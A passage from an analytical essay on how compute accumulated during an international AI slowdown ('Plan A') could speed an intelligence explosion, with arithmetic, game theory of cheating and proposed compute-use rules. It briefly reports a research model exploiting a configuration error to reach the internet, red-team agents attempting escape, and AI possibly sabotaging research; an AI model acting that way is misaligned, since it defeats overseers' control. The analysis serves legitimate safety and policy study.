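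The second pause was shorter, at 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that in September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that RL training and the internal use of frontier models restarted that day.

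Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry attributed the two companies' pauses to an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI.

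OpenAI spent its pauses repairing security weaknesses, so a defector that cared less about safety could probably have restarted sooner. The defector could also have skipped the new monitoring, which OpenAI estimates uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. But OpenAI was returning to familiar work on systems it had already set up. Converting a data centre that runs AI office workers into a research cluster would involve more changes, so the month or more that OpenAI needed to move some jobs to new systems may be a better guide to how long the conversion would take.

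Neither company appears to have disclosed how many chips its pauses freed or how it used them in the meantime. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new systems first, and during the September pause it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. It gave no figures for the compute involved.

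Experts told Fortune that the compute OpenAI used to investigate the July break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At its 2025 rate, OpenAI spends over $600 million on cloud compute in two weeks, so the investigation could have occupied only a small part of its chips. The rest may have served customers, run other research or stood idle.

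## How much extra compute would shorten an intelligence explosion

A defector that moved its chips to capabilities research would improve its AI faster than it could have in 2030. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. His most alarming numbers depend on this estimate, but he cites it in the Forethought post without deriving it.

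### The arithmetic

If the ratio is the same at every scale, it amounts to a formula:

speed-up = (compute relative to 2030)^0.7

The exponent is 0.7 because 10 to the power 0.7 is about 5. By 2033, when Davidson expects the world's compute to have grown a hundredfold, the speed-up is 5 × 5 = 25, and an explosion that would have lasted a year takes about two weeks. By 2040, when compute has grown ten-thousandfold, or by four factors of ten, the speed-up is 625 and the same explosion takes 14 hours. Davidson rounds these figures to about 600 and "as little as a single day".

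If each tenfold increase in compute only doubled the speed (an exponent of 0.3), ten years of Plan A's build-up would speed up the explosion less than three years would with Davidson's exponent. The table compares the two exponents. It includes increases of 8 and 1,000 times, which the world would reach in 2033 and 2040 if its compute only doubled every year.

| Compute relative to 2030 | Speed-up at 5x per 10x | Length of a one-year explosion | Speed-up at 2x per 10x | Length of a one-year explosion |
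|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8x | 4.3x | 12 weeks | 1.9x | 28 weeks |
| 100x | 25x | 2 weeks | 4x | 13 weeks |
| 1,000x | 125x | 3 days | 8x | 6.5 weeks |
| 10,000x | 625x | 14 hours | 16x | 23 days |

These multiples are for the whole world's compute, but a single company or country would probably run the explosion. If America's share of the total fell from 80% to 35%, its compute would have grown about 4,400 times by 2040, which would shorten a one-year American explosion to about 25 hours. If a stock of compute had grown a hundredfold, a defector that diverted a tenth of it could still shorten a one-year explosion to ten weeks.

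The year is only an example. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. More compute would add to this progress.

### Where the exponent could come from

A simple model can produce an exponent like Davidson's. It is an illustration, much cruder than the AI Futures Project's own model. Let S stand for the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling S lets the same chips do twice as much AI work. Software then improves at this rate:

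growth rate of S = k · R^λ · S^(−β)

Here R is the total research input and k is a constant. The exponent β (beta) reflects how much harder further improvements become as software gets better. The exponent λ (lambda), which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls the "stepping-on-toes parameter", accounts for duplicated effort. When λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel partly repeat each other's work, so doubling the research input less than doubles the rate of progress.

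Research input, R, comes from compute for experiments, C, and the labour of AI researchers, L. The model assumes constant returns, so doubling both C and L doubles R. Once AIs do all the research, L is proportional to S × C, where S is software efficiency, because a developer with twice as many chips or software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers.

Now multiply the compute by some factor x, and suppose the developer keeps dividing it between experiments and AI researchers in the same way. At any given level of software, C and L both rise by a factor of x. R therefore rises by x, and the growth rate by x^λ. Since this is true at every level of S, the time needed to get from any level of software to any higher one falls by a factor of x^λ. The time T is

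T = C^(−λ) × (a quantity that depends only on the starting and finishing levels of S)

With λ at 0.7, ten times the compute makes the explosion five times faster, as in Davidson's estimate. With no duplicated work, λ would be 1 and speed would rise in proportion to compute, so a hundredfold increase would make the explosion a hundred times faster. Davidson's exponent is plausible if a large population of AI researchers wastes some, but not too much, of its effort on duplicated work.

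In the model, a defector that adopted the algorithms the Consortium has banned would start from a higher S, so it would have less progress left to make and would also progress faster.

The AI Futures Project's model is one of a family of forecasts based on "effective compute", which combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), earlier forecasts of this kind estimated how much compute it would take to match the human brain, and Davidson's Full Takeoff Model added the effect of automating AI research. In the project's model, AI automates coding first and then "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth doing, before the intelligence explosion begins.

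Humans still do part of the research during those earlier stages. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "automated coder" as an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Even with such an AI, the company could depend on people to choose experiments, and extra chips wouldn't give it more of those people. The simple model leaves out this dependence on people because it starts once AI does all the research. A single exponent is therefore most reasonable if the agreement fails after full automation or just before it.

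### Work that extra chips would not speed up

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists five resources that could become scarce as AI improves itself: human labour, data, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, and compute for training. A defector with a hundred times as many chips would have much more of all three kinds of compute, but not more human researchers. Data is a mixed case because AI companies can generate much of the data they need with their existing AI systems.

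*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research as many tasks, some of which only humans can do, where a shortage of work on one task limits what the others can achieve. Better AI gets more research out of each unit of compute and also takes over some of the human tasks. Extra chips running the same AI increase the amount of research AI can do, but they don't take over any more of the human tasks, so even millions of additional AI researchers would soon be held back by how much work the same few humans could do.

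Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, shows how much a small amount of such work matters. If a fraction h of a project always takes the same time and the rest goes s times faster, the whole project goes 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s) times faster. If 10% of the work in a year-long explosion doesn't speed up, Davidson's 25x becomes about 7x and his 625x becomes just under 10x, so the explosion lasts at least five weeks however many chips the defector has. If the fixed part is only 1%, the speed-ups are about 20x and 86x, and the explosion could take as little as four days. A small amount of fixed work therefore changes the two-week estimate for 2033 much less than the 14-hour estimate for 2040.

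Some experiments take a fixed amount of time, however much compute is available. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of the Forethought post gives the example of a task where each attempt takes a week to produce a result. More compute lets researchers make more attempts at once, but they still have to wait a week to learn anything from the first round. To fit a year of progress into a day, AI researchers would have to avoid almost all such delays from the start, before they could find out whether their shortcuts worked.

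Training new models causes the longest delay. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a new state-of-the-art model takes about three months, though developers can fine-tune an existing model much faster. At three months each, a developer could train four new models in succession in a year. To fit four into 14 hours, a defector would have to train each in three and a half hours and do all other work while the models train.

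Extra chips could shorten training considerably. If training scaled perfectly, a three-month run would take 22 hours on a hundred times as many chips. But each update to a model depends on the one before, which limits how far a developer can split up a run. Under Plan A, companies also use their growing compute to train larger models. If training runs grow as fast as the number of chips, each run takes as long as before. AI researchers might still find faster ways to train, or make most of their progress by improving existing models. Forethought expects delays could shrink during an explosion.

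Forethought's essay also estimates that progress could in theory reach at most about 100 times its recent pace, with effective training compute doubling roughly every day instead of every three months. Davidson's 25x and 625x are multiples of the pace during an intelligence explosion, which is already faster than recent progress. If an explosion fits three years of recent progress into one year, a 25x speedup would bring it to 75 times the recent pace, which is below the maximum, but a 625x speedup would bring it to almost 1,900 times, far above the maximum.

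At the maximum speed, three years of progress would take 11 days. If extra compute doesn't raise that maximum, those three years of progress might happen only slightly faster if the agreement failed in 2040 than if it failed in 2033, even with 100 times as many chips.

### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

The most common argument against a software-driven explosion is that AI researchers would run out of compute for experiments. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* gives the AI 2027 team's reply that smarter researchers can make better use of the same compute, and that improved algorithms account for about half of AI scaling since 2020. Sceptics answer that finding those algorithms took experiments, and that finding the next ones will too.

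Economists would treat this as a question about the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one resource can replace another. Suppose research labour and compute for experiments start out equally important, and the number of AI researchers grows a hundredfold while the compute stays the same. Total research input grows about 30-fold if σ is 2, 10-fold if σ is 1, and only twofold if σ is 0.5. If σ is close to zero, the additional researchers achieve almost nothing because every useful idea has to wait for an experiment.

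*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ for leading AI developers with two models, which give opposite results. In the baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, which would allow AI to speed up its own improvement without much more compute. The second model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments and puts σ at about zero, which suggests that extra research labour would not cause explosive progress unless compute grew in proportion.

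The two results differ because of a modelling choice that the data can't settle. Whitfill and Wu call their work a first empirical estimate, point to limits in their measures of research compute and wages, and propose randomised trials to measure σ more directly. The later *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* doesn't resolve the disagreement because it deliberately leaves shortages of compute for experiments and training out of its model.

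Dry tinder would still be dangerous if σ were zero. A σ of zero is an argument against an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, but Plan A multiplies the stock. In the example above, if compute for experiments also grows a hundredfold, research input rises a hundredfold whatever the value of σ. The people most convinced that a shortage of compute limits AI research therefore have the strongest reason to expect a large effect from adding more.

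However, that effect could be smaller if researchers can trust a new algorithm only after testing it on a model as large as the best existing ones. If the largest training runs have also grown a hundredfold by 2033, the larger stock of compute allows no more full-scale tests at a time than the 2030 stock did. If those runs have grown tenfold, the larger stock allows ten times as many tests, and Davidson's formula gives a speed-up of 5 instead of 25.

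A defector could avoid this problem by testing ideas on smaller models. With a hundred times the compute, it could run a hundred times as many experiments at the scale that was normal in 2030. Its progress would depend on how often techniques that work in small models also work in large ones. For full-scale tests, Plan A's emphasis on larger models would partly offset the danger from the extra chips.

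### Whether more compute could create an explosion

Davidson also suggests that dry tinder could turn a safe situation into a dangerous one. Suppose that without a deal, a shortage of compute would prevent any software-driven explosion, and the risk of human extinction would be 10%. He argues that a deal that let compute pile up and then collapsed could create a fast explosion that would otherwise never have happened. The fivefold rule can't be used to show this, because it only covers how much faster an explosion would be if one were going to happen anyway.

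In the simple model, better software allows more AI research but also makes the next improvement harder to find. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger. Let θ (theta) be the percentage by which research input rises when AI labour alone rises by 1%. As software improves, progress accelerates if λ × θ is greater than β and slows down if λ × θ is less than β.

The amount of compute doesn't appear in this condition, and it doesn't change θ at a given level of software. θ depends on the balance between researchers and compute for experiments, and a larger stock of chips runs proportionately more AI researchers and more experiments. Even if σ is close to zero, a project with a hundred times as many chips reaches the experiment bottleneck sooner but at the same level of software, because it also has a hundred times as many AI researchers, who need a hundred times as much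 compute for their tests.

Forethought thinks a fully automated software loop has about a 50% chance of accelerating. The essay cites Davidson and Houlden's estimate that each doubling of research effort produces about 1.2 doublings of software efficiency. The loop accelerates if this number is above 1, but their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so it could easily be below 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In the simple model, a hundredfold increase in compute would not change these odds.

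Davidson's claim therefore needs a further assumption. One possibility is that "no explosion" just means progress too slow to be dangerous. Suppose the quality of AI software takes three months to double in 2030 and each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, would take almost eight years. At 25 times the speed, they would take less than four months. Progress would still slow with each doubling, so this would not strictly be an explosion, but governments would have little time to react.

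Some discoveries may also require an experiment above a minimum size, a threshold that the simple model leaves out. A test that would occupy all of a developer's chips for ten years is impractical, but with a hundred times the compute it would take about five weeks. If such tests revealed a much better way to build AI, a large stock of compute could start a feedback loop that a small stock could not.

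Plan A permits larger training runs, so the extra compute could also produce more capable AI before the deal breaks down. AI that still needs people for important parts of research in 2030 might do all of it in the mid-2030s. The simple model misses this change too, because it assumes that AI already does all the research. This seems the most likely way for Plan A to create the conditions for an explosion, since greater capability is one of its main aims. However, those conditions would result from the AI systems that the agreement permits as well as from the number of chips.

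Finally, the factories and robots built under the deal could strengthen the loop. In the simple model, compute is fixed during an explosion, but AI could design better chips and robots could build more of them. Forethought estimates a 75% chance that software and chip design together would produce accelerating progress, rising to about 90% if AI also automated chip production. But new chip technology takes many months to introduce, and factories take years to build. AI-run factories could turn a slowing software loop into lasting acceleration, but probably not within days.

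### How strong the feedback loop is now

By November 2026 there was better evidence about how much AI speeds up its own development. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR data on training, compute and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

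The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers.

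Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies move faster. He agreed that AI speeds up Anthropic's research but found it hard to tell exactly how much.

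The measurement may also be misleading. The index consists of easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate progress on real work, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR found no serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this finding. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

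These findings count somewhat against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck hypothesis. If extra research labour were useless without proportionately more compute, AI assistance should not have sped up progress this much while training compute grew no faster than before. But the evidence is indirect, because Anthropic may have given more compute to experiments, or its researchers may have used AI to choose better ones.

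Other figures from the same investigation suggest that extra labour has limited effects. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If research labour had increased 12-fold and AI had made overall progress 1.7 times faster, the exponent on labour alone would be about 0.2. Davidson's 0.7 applies when labour and compute grow together, so both numbers could be right if experiments are an important constraint. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence, and the staff may have overestimated how much the AI helped them. The published data are also not enough to tell how fast Anthropic would have gone with ten times the compute, so the exponent that matters most for dry tinder remains unmeasured.

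The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts because of METR's work. The figure of 1.7 comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who use it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the part of the acceleration that AI caused. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now think that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo's earlier median was the end of 2028.

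Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors. One of their methods, extrapolating from staff reports, gives mid-2028, while their main model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. If the 2027 forecast is right, a deal signed in 2029, as in Plan A, would come too late to stop companies just before the explosion.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, reads the recent evidence very differently. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares popular forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their employees use AI. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than in benchmarks. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly from June to October than the AI 2027 scenario implied.

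Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because Anthropic has not released comparable detail, and task length is a different measure from the overall pace of model improvement. Naam and METR could both be right, because AI that fails at long projects can still speed up research by helping people with many short tasks. But the kind of explosion Davidson describes requires AI that can carry out research projects without waiting for people, and Naam's data are a reason to think this may take longer than the AI Futures Project now expects.

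## Why the reserve makes an agreement less stable and its collapse more dangerous

The prospect of a very short intelligence explosion could change how governments behave long before one starts. Davidson argues in the Forethought post that it makes the pause unstable, because a project that ran a secret explosion could have superintelligence within a week. That would give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could stop it. A government that fears this is tempted to act first. He also argues that if the agreement collapsed openly, the race that followed would be faster and more dangerous than one with no prior agreement.

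### The temptation to move first

A simple game between two countries shows how the temptation grows. The payoffs are invented, and only their order and rough size matter.

Each country either keeps the deal or cheats by secretly starting an intelligence explosion. If both keep it, each gets 10 points. If both cheat, they race and get 4 each, because a race is dangerous and either side could lose. If only one cheats and reaches superintelligence before the other can react, the cheater gets 8 and the other gets 0. If the other reacts in time, they race and again get 4 each. A successful cheater gets 8 rather than 10 because it might lose control of an AI built so quickly.

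The defector's chance of success depends on how long the explosion takes compared with the honest country's reaction time. If the honest country needs a month to discover the violation and start its own explosion, a defector whose explosion takes a year is only a twelfth of the way through when the other side starts. If the explosion takes two weeks, as in Davidson's estimate for 2033, the defector finishes before the other side starts. The table uses assumed success rates for a lone defector of 10% when the explosion takes a year and 90% when it takes two weeks.

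| Outcome | Explosion takes a year | Explosion takes two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the deal | 10 each | 10 each |
| One cheats: average for the defector | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| One cheats: average for the honest country | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Both cheat | 4 each | 4 each |

A country that fully trusted its rival would keep the deal in both cases, since 10 is more than 7.6. But few governments trust each other that much. Let q be the chance, in one country's judgement, that the other is cheating, and let s be the chance that a lone defector succeeds. The country's average payoffs are:

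keeping the deal = 10(1 − q) + q(4 − 4s)

cheating = (1 − q)(4 + 4s) + 4q

Keeping the deal is better as long as q is less than 1 − (2/3)s. With a year-long explosion, the country should keep the deal unless it is at least 93% sure that its rival is cheating. With a two-week explosion, cheating becomes the better choice once it is 40% sure. Each side knows that the other can do the same calculation, which gives it another reason for suspicion. A failed inspection that would lead to a diplomatic protest if an explosion took a year could end the deal if it took two weeks.

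Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who do best by catching a stag together but settle for hares when they doubt each other. If a government wants badly enough to win alone, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which cheating is the better choice whatever the other side does. For example, if it values winning alone at 12 instead of 8, it does better by cheating once the chance of success passes 75%, even if it is certain that its rival is honest.

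Danger can make cheating less attractive. If a two-week explosion were so risky that a lone victory was worth only 5 and a race only 2, a country should keep the deal until its suspicion reached about 75%. The governments most afraid of losing control of AI therefore have the least reason to cheat, and a short explosion is most destabilising when leaders believe they could control it.

How bad it would be to lose also matters. A July 2026 review of Plan A on the forum LessWrong asks whether finishing third would ruin a group or merely leave its members billionaires while the winners became trillionaires. In the original game, if the loser got 4 points instead of 0, an honest country would lose nothing by trusting its rival, and keeping the deal would always be the better choice. A promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could in theory have this effect, but the loser could not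 enforce it.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) considers whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before anyone has artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities in every area. Plan A deliberately prolongs a similar period, keeping both countries close to an intelligence explosion for about ten years. They can wait that long safely only if inspection keeps their suspicions of each other low.

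### More projects that could cheat

The game has two players, but in reality the number of players would grow as compute did. If everyone's compute grew a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, a company with 1% of the leading project's compute in 2033 would have as much as the leader had in 2030. It would also have the algorithms the leader had published.

According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A deliberately spreads AI so that no single project can build an overwhelming lead. This makes it harder for one company or government to seize power, but it also gives every participant more rivals to worry about.

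Suppose a country has 19 rivals instead of one, and any of them could win with a two-week explosion. It still keeps the deal only if it thinks the chance that at least one of them is cheating is below 40%. If the rivals decide independently and are equally likely to cheat, each one's chance of cheating has to be below 3%. In reality their decisions would be linked. Good inspection would deter all of them, but discovering one defector could persuade several others to cheat.

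At first, though, most of these projects would be less dangerous than the leader. In Davidson's example, a company with only as much compute as the leader had in 2030 would need a year to complete an intelligence explosion, just as the leader would have then, so inspectors would have much more time to find it. By 2040, after another hundredfold increase in compute, the same company could do it in two weeks. The number of projects that could win before anyone reacted might therefore be small in 2033 and large by the end of the decade.

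### How likely the deal is to fail

Plan A puts the chance that the deal breaks down or degrades significantly within ten years at about 50%. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives the figure as roughly 48%. He objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't assume the political transformation the policy depends on.

One co-author also estimates a 35–40% chance of failure in the first five years, with wide error bars. He or she attributes about half of that to deals that dissolve and half to deals that survive but stop working properly. If both estimates are right, a deal that lasted five years would have only a 13–20% chance of failing in the next five.

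A larger reserve makes cheating more tempting, so it is odd that the risk falls while the reserve grows. The co-author attributes this to better AI, which would help develop technologies that stabilise the deal. The scenario includes reliable lie detection for both people and AI systems, which would let leaders prove that they were not cheating. The LessWrong reviewer puts the chance of lie detection arriving in time at about 70%. Another commenter thinks that bringing AI closer to dangerous levels could weaken a deal, because the parties would have passed a natural place to stop.

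Even if the risk falls, it may fall too late, because more than two thirds of the ten-year risk and most of the build-up in compute come in the first five years.

The history of arms control is the main reason to expect a breakdown. Scott Alexander points out in his Astral Codex Ten post that START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, together lasted a few decades. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Two precedents are too few to establish a failure rate, but they make the team's 50% estimate look reasonable.

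Alexander also describes pressures that those treaties did not face. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio would increase ninefold in ten years, and China might fear that the United States could crush it. Plan A would limit and monitor AI-driven industry to prevent this. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a dangerous AI that needs a city-sized data centre today might one day run on a university laboratory's hardware. Inspectors could then no longer rule out cheating. Alexander concludes that the parties should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

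The LessWrong reviewer is somewhat more hopeful. The reviewer thinks that the Baruch Plan, a US proposal in the late 1940s for international control of atomic energy, was not hopelessly far from working, and that today's great powers are further from a cold war than they were then. But the reviewer also finds it worrying that an actual nuclear agreement took so long.

A complete halt might be no more durable. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that such a pause would almost certainly collapse within a few years or decades, and that the race might resume in worse geopolitical conditions. The co-author who gave the five-year estimate guesses, though not confidently, that Plan S would be more likely to fail than Plan A because the parties to Plan S would lack the better AI that could stabilise the deal.

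### When a deal is worth the risk of a faster race

A deal that fails half the time can still be worth making. If b is the chance of breakdown, the deal lowers the total risk of catastrophe only if:

(1 − b) × (risk if the deal holds) + b × (risk after breakdown) < risk without a deal

An optimist might put the risk of catastrophe at 10% without a deal and 2% under a deal that holds. If the deal has a 50% chance of breaking down, the case where it holds contributes 1 percentage point to the total risk. For the deal to reduce the total, the case where it breaks down must contribute less than 9 points, so the risk after a breakdown has to be below 18%. If a faster race raised that risk to 40%, the total would be 21%, more than double the risk without a deal.

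A pessimist might put the risk of catastrophe at 60% without a deal and 5% if the deal holds. Even if a breakdown made catastrophe certain, the total risk with the deal would be 52.5%, so the deal is better whatever happens after a breakdown.

All these numbers are illustrative. The table shows the highest risk after breakdown at which each person should still want the deal.

| Chance of breakdown | Optimist: 10% without a deal, 2% if it holds | Pessimist: 60% without a deal, 5% if it holds |
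|---|---|---|
| 25% | 34% | No limit |
| 50% | 18% | No limit |
| 80% | 12% | 74% |

Davidson makes the same contrast with more extreme numbers. If an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, running it 100 times faster can't make the outlook much worse. But someone who expects no software-driven explosion and puts extinction risk at 10% has much more to lose if dry tinder could cause such an explosion.

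The 50% estimate may overstate how often a race would follow, because it includes deals that weaken without collapsing. If those make up half of the failures over ten years, as in the five-year estimate, the chance of an open collapse is about 25%, and the optimist's limit rises from 18% to 34%. But a weakened deal would be more dangerous than one that worked, so the 2% risk assumed for a working deal would have to rise too, which would bring the limit somewhat below 34%.

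This calculation also leaves out who wins the race. The United States has ten times as much compute as China before the deal, but less than twice as much by 2040. Publishing the algorithms also removes most of its lead in software. If the deal then broke down and both countries kept their data centres, China would be much more likely to win than if there had never been a deal. Davidson thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator. He still considers this objection far from decisive, because he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance.

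### Whether speed is the main danger

Davidson assumes that a faster explosion is more dangerous. The LessWrong reviewer doubts that speed is a major cause of risk and expects the danger to depend on how much people know about aligning AI when the explosion starts. That knowledge would grow throughout the pause, so a race in 2033, though faster than one in 2030, would start with three more years of research. The reviewer adds that an explosion wouldn't necessarily run at the highest possible speed, because people and AI systems have some influence over its pace.

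In the optimist's example, if the risk starts at 10%, a faster race can multiply it by 1.8 before the deal does more harm than good. If alignment research during the pause had already halved the risk to 5%, the faster race could multiply it by 3.6 before reaching that point.

But speed also reduces the time people have to use what they know. Suppose an explosion goes through four generations of AI. If it lasts a year, people have three months to test each generation, argue about the results and decide whether to continue. If it lasts two weeks, they have less than four days. AI systems could do much of the testing, but someone would still have to decide whether to trust those systems.

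Some of the knowledge might not apply to the new systems either. A Plan A co-author warns that safety research on one kind of AI may be of little use for the next. If there had been a long slowdown before the invention of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, most of the research from that period would have been wasted, the co-author says. Under Plan A, researchers would mainly study models that reason in readable text. A country that started racing would be under pressure to adopt the banned methods, which researchers would have studied less.

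A country can hold back more safely if it is ahead. If its rival started a month later and needed two weeks, the leader could take six weeks and still finish first. Plan A makes such leads less likely by making the algorithms public and spreading compute more evenly. After an open collapse, the two countries might start at almost the same time, and each would have to trust the other to go slowly just after their agreement had failed.

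The reviewer's objection is therefore strongest if the deal fails late, after billions of AI workers have spent years on alignment. It is weaker if the deal fails in the third or fourth year, when compute would have grown a hundredfold or more but the research would have had little time to produce results. The reviewer reaches no firm conclusion and is quite uncertain how risky the growth in compute would be.

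The Plan A co-author who warns about wasted research also writes that a slowdown that is too early or badly governed could be worse than none. It could use up the political will for a pause and the leading country's head start, and leave more compute in the world to speed up the race. Even a well-managed slowdown might do harm if nobody dealt with the dry tinder.

The same co-author estimates the chance of a "great future" at 95% with ten years of well-executed Plan A, 50% with a naive ten-year slowdown and 20% with no slowdown. The naive slowdown relies on harsh compute caps and makes no exception for safety research, because the regulators can't tell it apart from capabilities research.

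If the first two figures apply to slowdowns that last the full ten years, a slowdown could have a high chance of breaking down and still be worthwhile. Suppose a breakdown ruled out a great future. With a 50% chance of breakdown, Plan A would still lead to a great future 47.5% of the time, more than twice as often as no slowdown. It would stop being worthwhile only if the chance of breakdown were above 79%. With the same 50% chance, the naive slowdown would lead to a great future 25% of the time, only slightly more often than no slowdown, and it would stop being worthwhile if the chance of breakdown were above 60%.

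These are one person's judgements about a plan he helped write, and they start from a very pessimistic view of what happens without it. Someone who thought the chance of a great future was already 90% without a deal would find Plan A worth trying only if that chance were still at least 85% after a breakdown.

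## Rules and checks on what the compute is used for

The mildest response to dry tinder is to allow the chips but bar most of them from being used for capabilities research. Data centres would still be used to serve customers and study alignment, and their owners would still earn money. Governments would have to control only one use of compute, so they could keep most of the benefits that make Plan A attractive.

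The July 2026 open letter from employees of AI companies called for "pacing" frontier AI but didn't define the term. About a week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered four options for domestic regulation. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, responded to the same letter with a more cautious report that makes 23 recommendations for preparing to slow automated AI research if it proves dangerous.

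### Minimum shares for other work

The simplest of the four options would make frontier companies use their compute only to serve outside customers. Chips that customers didn't need would stand idle. People could still find more efficient ways to run existing models, but companies couldn't train new frontier models. The AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap that the government could impose with almost no preparation.

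Another option would let research resume on a small scale. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for capabilities research. Kokotajlo suggested a simpler split to Rodriguez and Cox, with 80% for customers and 20% for research and development. Under the 70/25 rule, companies would also agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data, so that they couldn't use customer service to improve their next model.

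The safety research has to be public because regulators would struggle to tell it apart from capabilities research, and many projects are both. A company that used its safety compute to improve capabilities would pay for work that also benefited its competitors. Auditors would see complete records, but companies could withhold some code from the public, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, which would do little harm even if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raise it once the rule seemed to work.

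The effect on the speed of progress could be large. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion take six times as long, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8, which is close to the fivefold ratio Davidson uses. The project also assumes that the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, giving capabilities research the equivalent of 10%. For a company that had been spending half its compute on research, as OpenAI did in 2025, that is a fivefold cut. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, an explosion that would have taken 18 months would take about 3.5 times as long, or a little over five years.

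But a fixed percentage becomes less restrictive as the stock of compute grows. After a hundredfold increase, 5% of the world's compute is five times as much as the whole world had at the start. If research had used half of the original stock, a government would have to cut research's share to 0.5% to keep the amount of compute it uses the same. The AI Futures Project lists absolute limits as a possible alternative to percentages, and they would suit a long agreement with growing compute much better.

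Another drawback, according to the project, is that a constant share provides most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. Time is most valuable late in the explosion, when progress is more dangerous and AI systems can help more with alignment.

### Limits on the AI that does the research

A government could restrict which AI systems may help with research instead of dividing up the compute. The AI Futures Project's best guess at such a rule is to permit only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would allow faster progress at first than minimum shares would, but slower progress later. It would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals.

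This rule has less effect if AI improves slowly, because a nine-month-old model is then almost as good as a new one. Sceptics about an intelligence explosion might therefore accept it more readily. Auditors would need to judge whether what the models are doing counts as AI research. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's post worries that new capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment, and that it would be hard to define when a model's training ends.

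The more serious problem for dry tinder is that the rule limits how good AI researchers can be but not how many a company can run. A company with a hundred times the chips could run a hundred times as many copies of the older model, along with their experiments. It would also have a better model ready to assign to research as soon as the rule lapsed.

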